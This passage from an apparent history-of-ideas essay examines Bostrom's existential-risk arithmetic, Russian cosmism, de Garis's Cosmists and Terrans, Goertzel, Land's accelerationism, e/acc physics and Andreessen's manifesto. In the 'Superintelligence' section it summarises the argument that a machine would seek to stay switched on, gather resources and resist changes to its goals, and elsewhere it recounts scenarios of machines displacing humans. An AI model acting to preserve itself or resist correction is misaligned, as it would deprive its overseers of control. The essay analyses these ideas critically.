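Bostrom's definition also includes a transhumanist judgement about what matters. He counted it as an existential disaster if humans survived but something permanently prevented them from becoming posthuman. By that standard, a world where ten billion people lived long and happy lives for a billion years, but never greatly changed their bodies or minds, could count as a catastrophe. People can want to prevent extinction without accepting that judgement.

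### The price of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate what humanity loses by waiting to settle space. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that a computer built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could run at once is therefore

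10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubted that software could be a person, he gave a second estimate that assumed ten billion biological humans around each star, which still puts the loss at more than ten trillion lives a second.

These figures seem to show that a utilitarian should hurry. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion because a delay loses only a small part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Let *T* be the number of years for which people could use the stars, and *p* the chance that they survive to do so. A delay of *D* years that raises this chance by one percentage point breaks even when

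(*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *D*) = *p* × *T*

which gives *D* = 0.01 × *T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01). Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is only one billion and survival is already 99 per cent likely, the break-even delay is ten million years. If the chance of survival is 50 per cent, it is almost twenty million. In the first case, a delay of one year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by as little as one in a billion. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should devote all their efforts to reducing existential risk.

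The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on several ethical premises. Creating additional happy people must be good in itself, and each life must count equally no matter how many others there are. Lives in the distant future must count about as much as present ones. People must also be willing to act on expected value, even when they can change a probability only slightly.

Bostrom's conclusion that a percentage point of safety is worth a delay of ten million years depends on his premise that benefits matter equally whenever they occur. He said that the loss from delay would still be enormous with some discounting of the future. But if people value each year's benefits 1 per cent less than those of the year before, a one-year delay reduces the value of everything that follows by about 1 per cent, so a percentage point of safety is worth a delay of only about one year. Most philosophers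 think it wrong to value people less merely because they live later, but anyone who does discount at a constant rate has to reject Bostrom's figure.

The argument also rests on a factual premise, that the danger will eventually pass. If the risk of extinction instead stayed at 10 per cent per century for ever, humanity would last only about nine more centuries on average, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add about ten years. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection. Someone who thinks existential risk is high therefore needs a reason to expect it to fall and stay low. Settling many planets might achieve that, but it would not obviously protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence.

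Bostrom considered the view of someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, the harm of extinction in 2003 would have been the loss of about 40 years from each of six billion lives. He called this a very large disaster, though comparable in scale to poverty and disease. But if people alive now have even a small chance of living long enough to share in the settlement of space, they have much to gain from both safety and speed, since they would die of old age during a long delay. This part of the paper supports haste more than its conclusion for utilitarians does.

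Others reject the premise that survival is good. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, sets out antinatalism, the view that extinction would be better than survival even if everyone born later would be happy. Few members of the public go that far, but few reason as Bostrom did either. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that Americans ranked reducing extinction risk sixth among eight social issues, behind healthcare and homelessness but ahead of car crashes. The median American thought there was a 5 per cent chance of extinction this century, and that this chance would have to reach 30 per cent for extinction to become society's highest priority. A short course in expected value did not change people's priorities. Bostrom may still be right, but his argument needed premises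 that most people either do not hold or do not act on.

### The institute and the book

Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to free the movement from what critics saw as "cultishness". By 2005 it had about 3,000 members. That year Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg from the Extropian list joined him. The institute gave academic jobs to people who studied extinction and superintelligence, until Oxford closed it in 2024. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

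Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public. He held that a machine's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, which he called the orthogonality thesis, and that almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing its goals. A machine with slightly wrong goals might therefore resist correction, and if it improved itself quickly, people might not get a second chance. Butler, Turing and Vinge had not explained why a machine without hatred or pride would seek control, and Bostrom's argument partly does. But it doesn't show that a superintelligence probably will have harmful goals. That depends on how people build and train it, and in 2014 nobody could examine anything close to such a machine.

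When Bostrom quoted Good in "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005), he left out Good's condition that the ultraintelligent machine be docile, but he included it in *Superintelligence* (2014).

### The ancestors transhumanists chose

Bostrom's history of transhumanism begins with Gilgamesh and the alchemists, then places the movement's roots in the Enlightenment and names Condorcet, Franklin, Haldane, Bernal, Stapledon and Good. It mentions neither Fedorov nor any other Russian cosmist. Its closest link to cosmism is Teilhard de Chardin, who had developed the idea of the noosphere alongside Vernadsky. Bostrom traced a religious version of the singularity from Teilhard to Frank Tipler, but wrote that it had not caught on among transhumanists.

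Bostrom thought Nietzsche's overman had only a superficial likeness to transhumanism. Max More replied to such doubts in a 2010 article, saying that Nietzsche had certainly influenced the movement because Nietzsche had influenced him. More also said that he had introduced the term "transhumanism" himself and discovered only later that Julian Huxley had used it. His testimony is good evidence on both points, since he was describing his own reading.

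Bostrom's treatment of Huxley also suggests that he put together part of this ancestry in retrospect. The original version of *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) dated Huxley's use of the word "transhumanism" to a 1927 book, and Bostrom later corrected the date to 1957. Someone who had learned the idea from the book itself would be less likely to make this mistake than someone looking for a movement's origins.

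Bostrom's omission of the cosmists is stronger evidence than Fedorov's absence from Turchin and Joslyn's manifesto, because Bostrom was looking for forerunners and included some very distant ones. He would probably have mentioned Fedorov if he had known of him and thought him important to the movement.

But the silence shows little about anyone else. As More's case shows, a well-informed member could misjudge what another had read. Bostrom named Alexander Chislenko, an emigrant from Leningrad, among the more thoughtful regulars on the Extropian list, and Chislenko could easily have heard of Fedorov. The silence also does not rule out indirect influence through a writer who had read the cosmists but did not name them.

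In a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered whether people should try to benefit those who lived in the past. He allowed that this could matter in principle, but thought any effect on them was likely to be small or even zero. Fedorov, by contrast, had thought the whole purpose of settling space was to bring them back to life.

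## The rediscovery of cosmism and its adoption by AI researchers, since 1970

Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanism left out the Russian cosmists, although Russian publishers had been printing anthologies of "Russian cosmism" for more than a decade. According to Siddiqi, the term probably first appeared in print in 1970, in an encyclopedia article on Vernadsky by the philosopher Renata Galtseva. In the same year Nikolai Gavriushin, a young philology graduate, gave a talk in Kaluga that he published in 1972 as "From the History of Russian Cosmism". *On the question of the history of the formation of Russian cosmism* gives the talk's full subtitle, which refers to a magazine published in Kaluga in 1804. That was twenty-five years before Fedorov was born, so the term could at first cover work that predated him.

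Fedorov had been obscure until then, but never completely forgotten. *Russian cosmism in the interpretation of modern Western philosophy* (Tumarkina, 2020) describes how Nikolai Setnitsky, a follower living in Harbin, China, reprinted part of Fedorov's main work in 1928 and sent copies to European libraries and exiled Russian philosophers. The American scholar George Young recalls in *The Russian Cosmists* (2012) that his surname put him last in line for topics in a 1964 Yale seminar on Dostoevsky, and that he chose Fedorov without knowing who he was. Young published an English introduction to Fedorov in 1979, so from then on an American interested in immortality could read about him without knowing Russian.

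In Moscow, Svetlana Semenova did the most to revive interest in Fedorov. She began publishing articles on him in the late 1970s, and in 1982 she and the philosopher Arseny Gulyga published a volume of his writings, which Siddiqi calls rather hastily edited. In 1988 enthusiasts held a national Fedorov conference in Borovsk, one of the towns where Tsiolkovsky had taught. In 1993 Semenova and Anastasia Gacheva published an anthology called *Russian Cosmism*, which brought together Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky, Vernadsky and several religious philosophers.

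The story that Fedorov had turned Tsiolkovsky's attention to space spread in the same period. Siddiqi thinks it probably began with an April 1971 newspaper article. Before then, few people considered Tsiolkovsky a philosopher, and the two most prominent histories of Russian philosophy from around 1950 do not mention him.

### A tradition or a label

Hagemeister spent ten years on a study of Fedorov, which was published in 1989 in about 400 copies, fewer than Fedorov's first volume. In a 2018 interview that Tumarkina quotes, he called Russian cosmism a hybrid ideology whose supposed members had practically nothing in common. As an example, he contrasted Pavel Florensky, an Orthodox priest, with Tsiolkovsky, who thought that every atom was alive. Siddiqi also objects that later writers found echoes of one thinker in another and treated these as proof that an active movement had existed in the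 early twentieth century.

Defenders of the tradition think the likeness is real. An essay in the art journal e-flux describes a cosmist "family of ideas" with a scientific and a religious branch, both of which hold that humans take part in creating the universe. Young groups his cosmists similarly. The Theosophical Society's *Navigating Spaceship Earth* adds the dream of universal immortality, and says that all the later cosmists developed their positions from Fedorov or sometimes against him. That historical claim is doubtful for Vernadsky, who probably never heard of Fedorov.

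Aleksandrov (2023), in *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, makes the fairer complaint that Hagemeister attacked the mixture of science and occultism that became popular in the last Soviet years without distinguishing it from the views of the major thinkers. But he also argues that these thinkers had no common political programme and often held opposite views. Tumarkina likewise insists that Fedorov, who wanted to transform everyone, and Tsiolkovsky, who wanted to remove the defective, had directly opposed plans. Both writers defend individual cosmists quite well, but in doing so they concede that the cosmists were not a school.

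A shared outlook is also too common to show a link to cosmism. Simakova (2016), in *No Man's Space*, writes that most cosmist theories include the pursuit of immortality, deliberate control of evolution, and an ethics that ties each person to past and future humanity. Bernal's 1929 book has the first two, though he had probably read none of the Russian cosmists. Vernadsky fits less well, although the anthologies include him. Krasnikov (2022) names him as the exception among cosmists on immortality in *Философия русского космизма* ("The Philosophy of Russian Cosmism"), a student paper that compares the core concepts of cosmism and transhumanism.

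Some of the thinkers now called Russian cosmists did know one another. Fedorov had a few followers, and in Kaluga Tsiolkovsky knew Alexander Chizhevsky, who believed that sunspots affected events in human society. Chizhevsky wrote an introduction to one of Tsiolkovsky's rocketry booklets in 1924, and Tsiolkovsky reviewed one of Chizhevsky's books the following year. For the most part, though, editors joined these small circles into one tradition from the 1970s onwards. "Russian cosmism" is still a usable label, as "pre-Socratic" is for early Greek philosophers who never heard the word, but it isn't evidence that the people it covers influenced one another or anyone in California.

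### De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans

The word "Cosmist" seems to have entered AI research independently of the Russians. Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains in Japan and later in China, was already writing about "artilects", or artificial intellects, in 1989. The subtitle of de Garis (1990), *The 21st. Century Artilect*, contains the phrase "the Ultra Intelligent Machine", which is almost exactly Good's term. By August 1997 he was calling people who wanted to build artilects Cosmists and their opponents Terrans. Finney (1997) reported this to the Extropian mailing list in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, after an interview in *Wired*. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2008) derived the first name from "cosmos" and the second from "terra", the earth, without mentioning the Russians.

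De Garis estimated how powerful artilects could be. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second, so the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second. He expected engineers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. A handheld object could then hold 10²⁴ bits and switch each of them 10¹⁵ times a second. That comes to 10³⁹ bits a second, though he gave the figure as roughly 10⁴⁰. An asteroid-sized machine might reach 10⁵².

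Heat would make this impossible with ordinary computing. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a handheld machine that erased 10⁴⁰ bits a second would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, well over a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knew such circuits would explode, so he relied on reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. Nobody has built a handheld machine like this. His figures also measure only speed, and he admitted that supercomputers close to the brain's speed were still far from intelligent.

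His Cosmists think human concerns are trivial beside a universe billions of years old, and they want to create minds able to explore and understand it. Building artilects would also satisfy their religious feelings without requiring them to believe in the supernatural. De Garis thought curiosity, profit and military rivalry between America and China would make artilects very hard to stop. Terrans fear that artilects might come to see humans as pests. Engineers would have to evolve such complicated machines rather than design every part, so nobody could predict what they would do. A third group, the Cyborgs, would add artilect components to their own brains, but they would look like artilects to a Terran.

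De Garis expected this dispute to end in war. He thought Terrans would have to strike before the machines became too strong to defeat, and Cosmists, expecting this, would arm themselves in advance. He predicted billions of deaths by extending a curve from the Napoleonic wars (1 million) through the First World War (20 million) to the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are far too few for such a forecast, and no larger war has occurred in the more than eighty years since 1945. His strategic reasoning is better, but it leaves out compromise. A treaty limiting the most dangerous machines, with inspections both sides trusted, would remove much of the reason to strike first.

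Hugo de Garis often asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, his term for machines far more intelligent than people, despite the risk. The votes usually fell between 60–40 and 40–60, and he described himself as highly ambivalent. His Cosmists, who would risk everyone's death to build artilects, have little in common with Fedorov beyond an interest in space. Fedorov refused to accept the permanent loss of even one person.

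### Goertzel's manifesto

The American AI researcher Ben Goertzel co-edited the conference volume that included de Garis's paper. In 2009 he began posting his own Cosmist philosophy online. When a reader of Goertzel (2009), *What Is Cosmism?*, asked whether he meant the Russian kind, de Garis's or neither, he answered that he felt "great spiritual and conceptual sympathy" with the Russians and that de Garis was a good friend. So he knew of both kinds before he published the book version, *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010).

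In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel wrote that he chose the word "Cosmism" "basically for lack of a better one". He thought "Transhumanism" put too much emphasis on humanity and "Singularitarianism" committed him to one kind of future. He thought earlier users of "Cosmism" had held views sympathetic to his own, but said he would largely ignore the particulars of those views. The book's back cover wrongly credits Tsiolkovsky and other Russians with introducing the term around 1900; Tsiolkovsky never used it.

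Goertzel says his main theme took hold when he was between six and nine and reading science fiction and books about Asian history and the Buddha. Two or three years later he read Peter Ouspensky, a Russian esoteric writer who had been involved in theosophy. Tsiolkovsky had also drawn on theosophy, which may partly explain why panpsychism appears in the work of both men. In *Some Cosmist Principles*, Goertzel (2010) starts from the idea that everything that exists has some form of awareness, and suggests that the universe as a whole may have one as well. But panpsychism is an old idea, and he could have met it in many other books.

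Goertzel dedicated the *Manifesto* to Valentin Turchin, the Soviet émigré who had co-written *The Cybernetic Manifesto*. The two worked together in New Jersey in the late 1990s and early 2000s, trying to commercialise one of Turchin's programming techniques, and they talked about immortality and AI. Turchin might therefore have introduced Goertzel to Fedorov's ideas, but Goertzel says they never explicitly discussed Cosmism. Turchin could have passed on an idea without naming its source, though Goertzel had formed his main theme long before they met.

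The evidence is better for a link through Giulio Prisco, who says the Russian cosmists influenced him very strongly. Prisco wrote a list of principles for a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers, and Goertzel edited it for the *Manifesto*. *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism* (Cannon, 2010) compares the resulting "Ten Cosmist Convictions" with Cannon's own Mormon transhumanism. The first conviction predicts that humans will merge with technology. The sixth predicts that people will eventually be able to resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". Fedorov's goal thus reached an AI researcher's book through Prisco, although the method changed from gathering atoms to copying information. Fedorov considered resurrection the duty of all humanity, while in the *Manifesto* it is only part of one of the ten convictions.

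Much of the book's outlook owes little to Fedorov. Goertzel defines Cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos, and its aims include joy, growth and freedom for all beings. He considers every belief open to revision and says that people may adopt Cosmism or not, a choice Fedorov never offered. He also applies it to artificial intelligence, uploading and virtual worlds, which the older cosmists had not imagined in anything like their present form.

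Goertzel had far more effect on the field through another term, "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper, but it did not catch on. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, suggested it to Goertzel as a book title. Goertzel used it for the book and then for a series of conferences, which began in Memphis in 2008. The term refers to a machine that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, as a person can, and several of the largest AI companies have made building one their goal.

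These companies adopted the term but not Cosmism. The people who call themselves Cosmists are still a small group, even though the "C" in Gebru and Torres's acronym TESCREAL stands for Cosmism. Prisco (2015), in *Viewpoints on Modern Cosmism*, called Goertzel's book "the Bible of modern Cosmism" and looked forward to having his picture taken with Fedorov someday "in the unknown elsewhere". Cannon was still revising his comparison in January 2026.

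### A congress in New York

In 2011 Dmitry Itskov, a Russian media entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative to make people immortal by that year. Its plan had four stages:

1. By 2020, people would control a robot body with their thoughts.
2. By 2025, surgeons would move a dying person's brain into such a body.
3. By 2035, engineers would transfer a person's mind to an artificial brain.
4. By 2045, the mind would have a body made of light, like a hologram.

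People with paralysis have moved robotic arms using brain implants, which is part of the first stage. The deadline for the second stage has passed without anyone coming close to achieving it.

Itskov held a congress in Moscow in 2012 and a second at Lincoln Center in New York in June 2013, where the speakers included Goertzel, Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The New York congress is a well-documented meeting of Russian and American believers in technological immortality, and Itskov has linked his aims to Fedorov. It cannot have been the source of the Americans' ideas, because Kurzweil and Minsky had been writing about machine minds for decades. Itskov's third stage also looks much more like the robot surgery Moravec described in 1988 than anything in Fedorov, so ideas may well have travelled mainly from America to Russia.

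### Cosmism as a national idea

Other Russians wanted cosmism to distinguish their country from America. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many officials felt that Russia needed a new state doctrine. In 1994 Vladimir Rubanov, deputy secretary of the Security Council and a former head of the KGB's analytical department, proposed cosmism as the basis of national identity, according to Juliette Faure (2021) in The Conversation. Terbish (2022), in *State Ideology, Science, and Pseudoscience in Russia*, describes a failed attempt in Kalmykia, a small republic on the Caspian Sea, where President Kirsan Ilyumzhinov built a state ideology from cosmism and Eurasianism, which treats Russia as a unique civilisation. Terbish points out that the Russian word for science, *nauka*, can cover almost any authoritative teaching, so followers could easily present such doctrines as scientific.

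The Izborsky Club has made the most persistent use of cosmism. This conservative think tank of about fifty academics, politicians, clerics and former officers began in 2012 and gets part of its money from the presidential administration. In November 2020 it devoted an issue of its journal to the contrast between cosmism and transhumanism. As Faure summarises the argument, transhumanists want to free individuals from human nature by merging them with machines, while cosmists seek to make humanity more spiritual and take the biblical promise of resurrection literally. The club wants an authoritarian state to develop advanced technology, as under Stalin, and calls its programme "technocratic traditionalism".

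The Izborsk Club is right about Fedorov's faith and the leading role he gave Russia. But he meant the common task for all peoples, and he wanted armies to control the weather instead of fighting each other. The Russian military, by contrast, named a strategic bomber *Izborsk* after the club in 2014. Tsiolkovsky fits the club's contrast between cosmism and Western transhumanism even less well, because he hoped humans would eventually become a kind of radiation, a more radical change than most Western transhumanists want.

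Faure argues that people at the highest levels of power increasingly share the club's vision. Her examples are stronger evidence of the club's access to officials, and of some borrowed language, than of an effect on policy. In 2019 the club's president, Aleksandr Prokhanov, presented a film about the national dream at the Russian parliament, and the head of the Constitutional Court quoted Gulyga, who had co-edited the 1982 Fedorov volume. Dmitry Rogozin, one of the officials close to the club, lost his post as head of the space agency in 2022.

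In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin telling Xi Jinping that repeated organ transplants might let people grow younger and even become immortal. Putin was talking about biotechnology, and the remark doesn't show that he got the idea from Fedorov, although it resembles cosmist thought.

### Artists and investors

Contemporary artists have taken up cosmism more enthusiastically than AI researchers have. Simakova describes the group Vverkh! ("Up!"), which recorded vibrations from the graves of Russian writers and scientists, including Vernadsky. Anton Vidokle made three films about the cosmists and later curated the 2023 Shanghai Biennale on the theme of the cosmos. Arseny Zhilyaev imagined a future in which humanity has spread through the universe and the Earth has become a museum run like a huge shopping mall.

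According to the publicity for e-flux's English anthology *Russian Cosmism*, Stalin suppressed cosmism and jailed or executed many "members of the movement". The Soviet state did shoot Florensky and send Muravyov and the Biocosmist Svyatogor to camps, but this does not show that they belonged to a single movement.

Writers on technology have also begun to compare Silicon Valley with the cosmists. A 2014 anthology of accelerationist writing included a text by Fedorov. Gelland (2023), in *A New Cosmist Moment*, warns that today's technological utopians may share the cosmists' fate. In his account, the Soviet state absorbed what was useful to it and dropped the goals of resurrection and immortality. The warning may be sound, but the history behind it is flawed. Gelland says that Korolev was a great fan of Fedorov, but Siddiqi found no sign that Fedorov inspired any major figure in the space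 programme. Genovese claims that Fedorov's talks in the Moscow library spread "like a web" until they inspired American techno-libertarians. This claim would need evidence of which techno-libertarians read Fedorov, and when.

Some of the best-known statements by technology investors are not evidence of cosmist influence. In a 2009 essay, Peter Thiel rejected "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". Fedorov would have agreed, but Thiel's essay does not mention him. Marc Andreessen ended a 2023 manifesto with a list of more than fifty "patron saints", including Kurzweil and von Neumann but no Russian cosmist. Elon Musk told a Russian audience in 2021 that SpaceX had named one of its largest conference rooms after Tsiolkovsky. He was honouring Tsiolkovsky as a pioneer of rocketry, and engineers can use Tsiolkovsky's equations without sharing his belief that atoms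 are alive.

An investor may well have praised Fedorov in an interview or talk, but that alone would not show that Fedorov was the source of the investor's hopes of defeating death or building superhuman machines.

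## Accelerationism from the 1990s to today

Marc Andreessen counts the British philosopher Nick Land among his "patron saints". In the early 1990s Land taught at the University of Warwick, where he and a circle of students and artists mixed cybernetics with French philosophy, rave music and science fiction. He expected capitalism to produce machines more intelligent than people and eventually to dispense with people, and he did not want to stop it.

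### Land's reversal of cybernetics

Norbert Wiener had valued negative feedback, which brings a system back towards a set point. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl. Land accepted the distinction but favoured positive feedback. In his 1992 essay "Circuitries", reprinted in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#Accelerate* (2014), he called Wiener "the great theoretician of stability cybernetics". He quoted Wiener's worry that the new science could serve good or evil, and answered that "we no longer judge at all". The quotation is evidence that Wiener influenced Land, although Land was arguing against him.

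Land complained that Wiener's followers recognised only one kind of positive feedback, a burst that soon wrecks the system. He thought there was also a "long-range runaway", in which a system redesigns itself as it grows and so does not burn out. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) described capital as such a circuit, in which commerce and industry stimulate each other and the process "grows in order to grow". He called humanity capital's "temporary host, not its master".

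A loop like this does not necessarily grow without limit. Suppose £100 of extra trade leads, through new factories, to another £80 of trade, which leads to another £64, and so on. The additions come to £500 and growth stops. If every £100 led to £120 instead, the total would keep growing without limit. Land gave no reason to think the return would stay above 100 per cent, and I. J. Good's earlier argument about self-improving machines had the same gap.

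Good, a member of the Ratio Club, is also a counterexample to Land's view of cybernetics as a science of stability, because the intelligence explosion Good described is a form of positive feedback.

Land departed furthest from the cyberneticians in 1993, when he called capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human resources. In 1943, Wiener and his colleagues had sought to explain purpose without letting future events cause present ones. Land's phrase is a memorable metaphor, but there is no evidence for it as a theory of causes.

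### The left-wing version

The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" to criticize this kind of thinking. By then Land had left Warwick, and he later settled in Shanghai. In 2012 he published "The Dark Enlightenment", an attack on democracy that became a founding text of the online far right.

In 2013, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted Noys's term in a socialist manifesto. In *Escape Velocities* (2013), Williams argued that Land had confused speed with acceleration. He thought capitalism moved fast, but only within limits set by profit, and that the best it now offered was "marginally improved consumer gadgetry". He wanted the left to take over existing systems of finance, production and logistics and put them to collective use.

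One of Williams's examples was Cybersyn, which the British cybernetician Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. Cybersyn linked factories by telex to a single mainframe computer, and it included software to check the factories' performance, a simulator of the economy and an operations room. In cybernetic terms, Williams was returning to the tradition of control that Land had rejected, but he added that this control would have to be experimental because nobody can predict a complex system exactly.

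Land replied that Williams and Srnicek had drawn an artificial line between capitalism and technology. He wrote that whatever consistently feeds acceleration is by its essence capital, which makes his claim true by definition. If a socialist state built the first superintelligence, Land could call that state capital, and the question of which system develops technology faster would remain unanswered. The philosopher Reza Negarestani made a broader version of this complaint in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), arguing that Land's position is immunised against reasons.

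In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) judged that left-wing accelerationism had largely faded while right-wing forms persisted, and he named two of them. Some far-right attackers use the term for violence meant to bring on racial conflict, and some people in the technology industry use it for the deregulated development of AI. The two groups share a label and some of the same reading, but those in the technology industry are not calling for terrorism.

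### The ancestors in *#Accelerate*

The 2014 anthology opens with a part called "Anticipations", with texts by Karl Marx, Samuel Butler, Nikolai Fedorov and the economist Thorstein Veblen. The editors, Mackay and Avanessian, described the book as "the construction of a genealogy", added that others were possible, and presented the older texts as material for later accelerationists to appropriate.

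Fedorov's inclusion therefore reflects later adoption, as the editors themselves nearly say. No known evidence shows that Land took anything from him. Fedorov hoped that humanity would give blind nature a purpose, whereas Land welcomed a process that no human would direct. The editors noticed this difference and wrote that Fedorov refused Butler's "machinic fatalism". He is closer to Williams, who in 2013 called for a "cosmist imperative" to explore space. Some left accelerationists had evidently taken up the word "cosmist" by then, but Land had already been writing for two decades.

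Samuel Butler's chapters on machines in *Erewhon* inspired the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who suggested in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) that revolutionaries might "accelerate the process" of the market rather than withdraw from it. Nick Land built on *Anti-Oedipus* and quoted it constantly, which indirectly connects *Erewhon* to accelerationism at Warwick.

The editors also wrote that Butler "develops Marx's extrapolations" about machinery. This cannot be right as a statement about influence, because the passage they printed comes from private notebooks that Marx wrote in 1857 and 1858. The notebooks were not published until 1939, and Butler died in 1902.

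### The thermodynamic argument of e/acc

According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, someone using the name Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022. He turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who went on to found the computing company Extropic. That July, Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, tried to derive the movement's programme from physics. Put in order, his argument is roughly this:

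1. Matter that receives a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more of the energy and dissipate it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore makes futures with more of this dissipation exponentially more probable.
3. Living things are such forms, and they replicate because more of them dissipate more energy.
4. Intelligence does the same job faster, by finding patterns that lead to new resources.
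5. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many agents, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that allocates resources among them.
6. People should therefore help this process along. They should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, on whatever physical substrate works best.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* also places the thermodynamic principle at the core of e/acc. England's work starts from a sound result in statistical physics, the fluctuation theorem. In a simplified form, for a small system in surroundings at a fixed temperature,

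probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = *e*^(*Q*/*kT*)

Here *Q* is the heat the process releases, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore hard to undo.

But the theorem compares a process only with its own reverse, so it does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they dissipate. The books in a library would release a great deal of heat if they burned, and the smoke would never turn back into books, yet they can last for centuries if nothing ignites them. When England compares two different outcomes, the answer depends on their energies, how easily the system can reach each of them, and how much work it absorbs along the way. Step 2 leaves out these factors.

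Dissipation is also a poor guide to intelligence. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, or roughly 14 watts per kilogram. A kilogram of firewood that burns in an hour gives off more than 4,000 watts. Verdon could correctly reply that a brain may eventually find far more energy than a fire can, but that argument depends on what intelligent beings choose to do rather than on thermodynamics.

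Early in the notes, Verdon writes that matter converts free energy into "more entropy". At the crucial point, when he turns to the will of the universe, he writes that civilisation converts it into "utility" instead. Entropy and utility are different, since setting fire to an oil field produces plenty of entropy without being useful.

Even if the physics were right, step 6 would not follow. Gravity pulls everything downwards, but people still build stairs. A reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. Her death might well be natural, but the doctor would still be wrong. The word "help" is also a problem, because if physics guarantees the outcome, no movement is needed to bring it about, and if physics does not guarantee it, people need some other reason to prefer it.

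The notes also contain a considerably better argument, which does not depend on thermodynamics. Regulators understand a complex economy poorly, so their interventions often misfire, and a society that permits many experiments adapts faster than one that permits few. Verdon cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster in a population with more variation in fitness. But selection works by eliminating failures, so it requires survivors. A town with twenty bakeries will still have bread if several go bankrupt, but if one AI system could kill everyone, nobody would be left to learn from that failure. Ignorance of complex systems also makes it hard to know that acceleration will end well.

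### The will of the universe in Kaluga and California

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the booklet *The Will of the Universe* in 1928. Like Verdon, he thought that nature had a direction and that humans should serve it, even if their successors were no longer human. But he expected the universe to bring happiness to every living atom, while Verdon uses "will of the universe" to mean a statistical tendency to use energy.

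No known text connects the two phrases. Verdon credits Jeremy England for the physics, and there is a note that Land also viewed capitalism as a form of intelligence. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023), Giulio Prisco quoted the passage about the will of the universe and agreed with it. He called e/acc a new instance of a spirit it shared with cosmism and the Extropians, but he did not mention Tsiolkovsky. His omission is the most telling because he had read about the Russian cosmists for decades.

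The evidence for Land's influence is much better. In a 1994 talk he predicted a "technocapital singularity", and the e/acc notes use the same unusual expression for the end point of the process that e/acc supporters want to speed up.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 borrows Land's vocabulary in a section called "The Techno-Capital Machine" and names him as one of its patron saints. Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a Saint in Unhinged Manifesto* pointed out that the list of saints also includes Filippo Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who became a fascist. Land is therefore a documented influence on the manifesto, though mostly on its language. He expected nothing human to survive, while Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, discussed how technology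 could improve the quality of human life.

Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the ideas he called enemies. He argued that AI could save lives, so those who delay it are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. 404 Media based the headline *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* on this argument.

Andreessen's argument counts the deaths that delay would cause but ignores those that haste might cause. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would end all death the day it arrived. At 150,000 deaths a day, the figure that had angered the young Yudkowsky, a year's delay would lead to about 55 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by two-thirds of a percentage point. Andreessen is right to object to delays that make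 nobody safer, but his argument cannot show that all delays are like that.

Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* argues that e/acc and effective altruism, a movement that includes many AI safety advocates, have almost the same vision of the future. This is a reasonable description of their long-term hopes, since both groups include people who want intelligence to fill the galaxy. But they disagree about whether anyone will survive the attempt to reach that future, and this disagreement matters much more to AI policy.

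### Machine successors in 2025 and 2026

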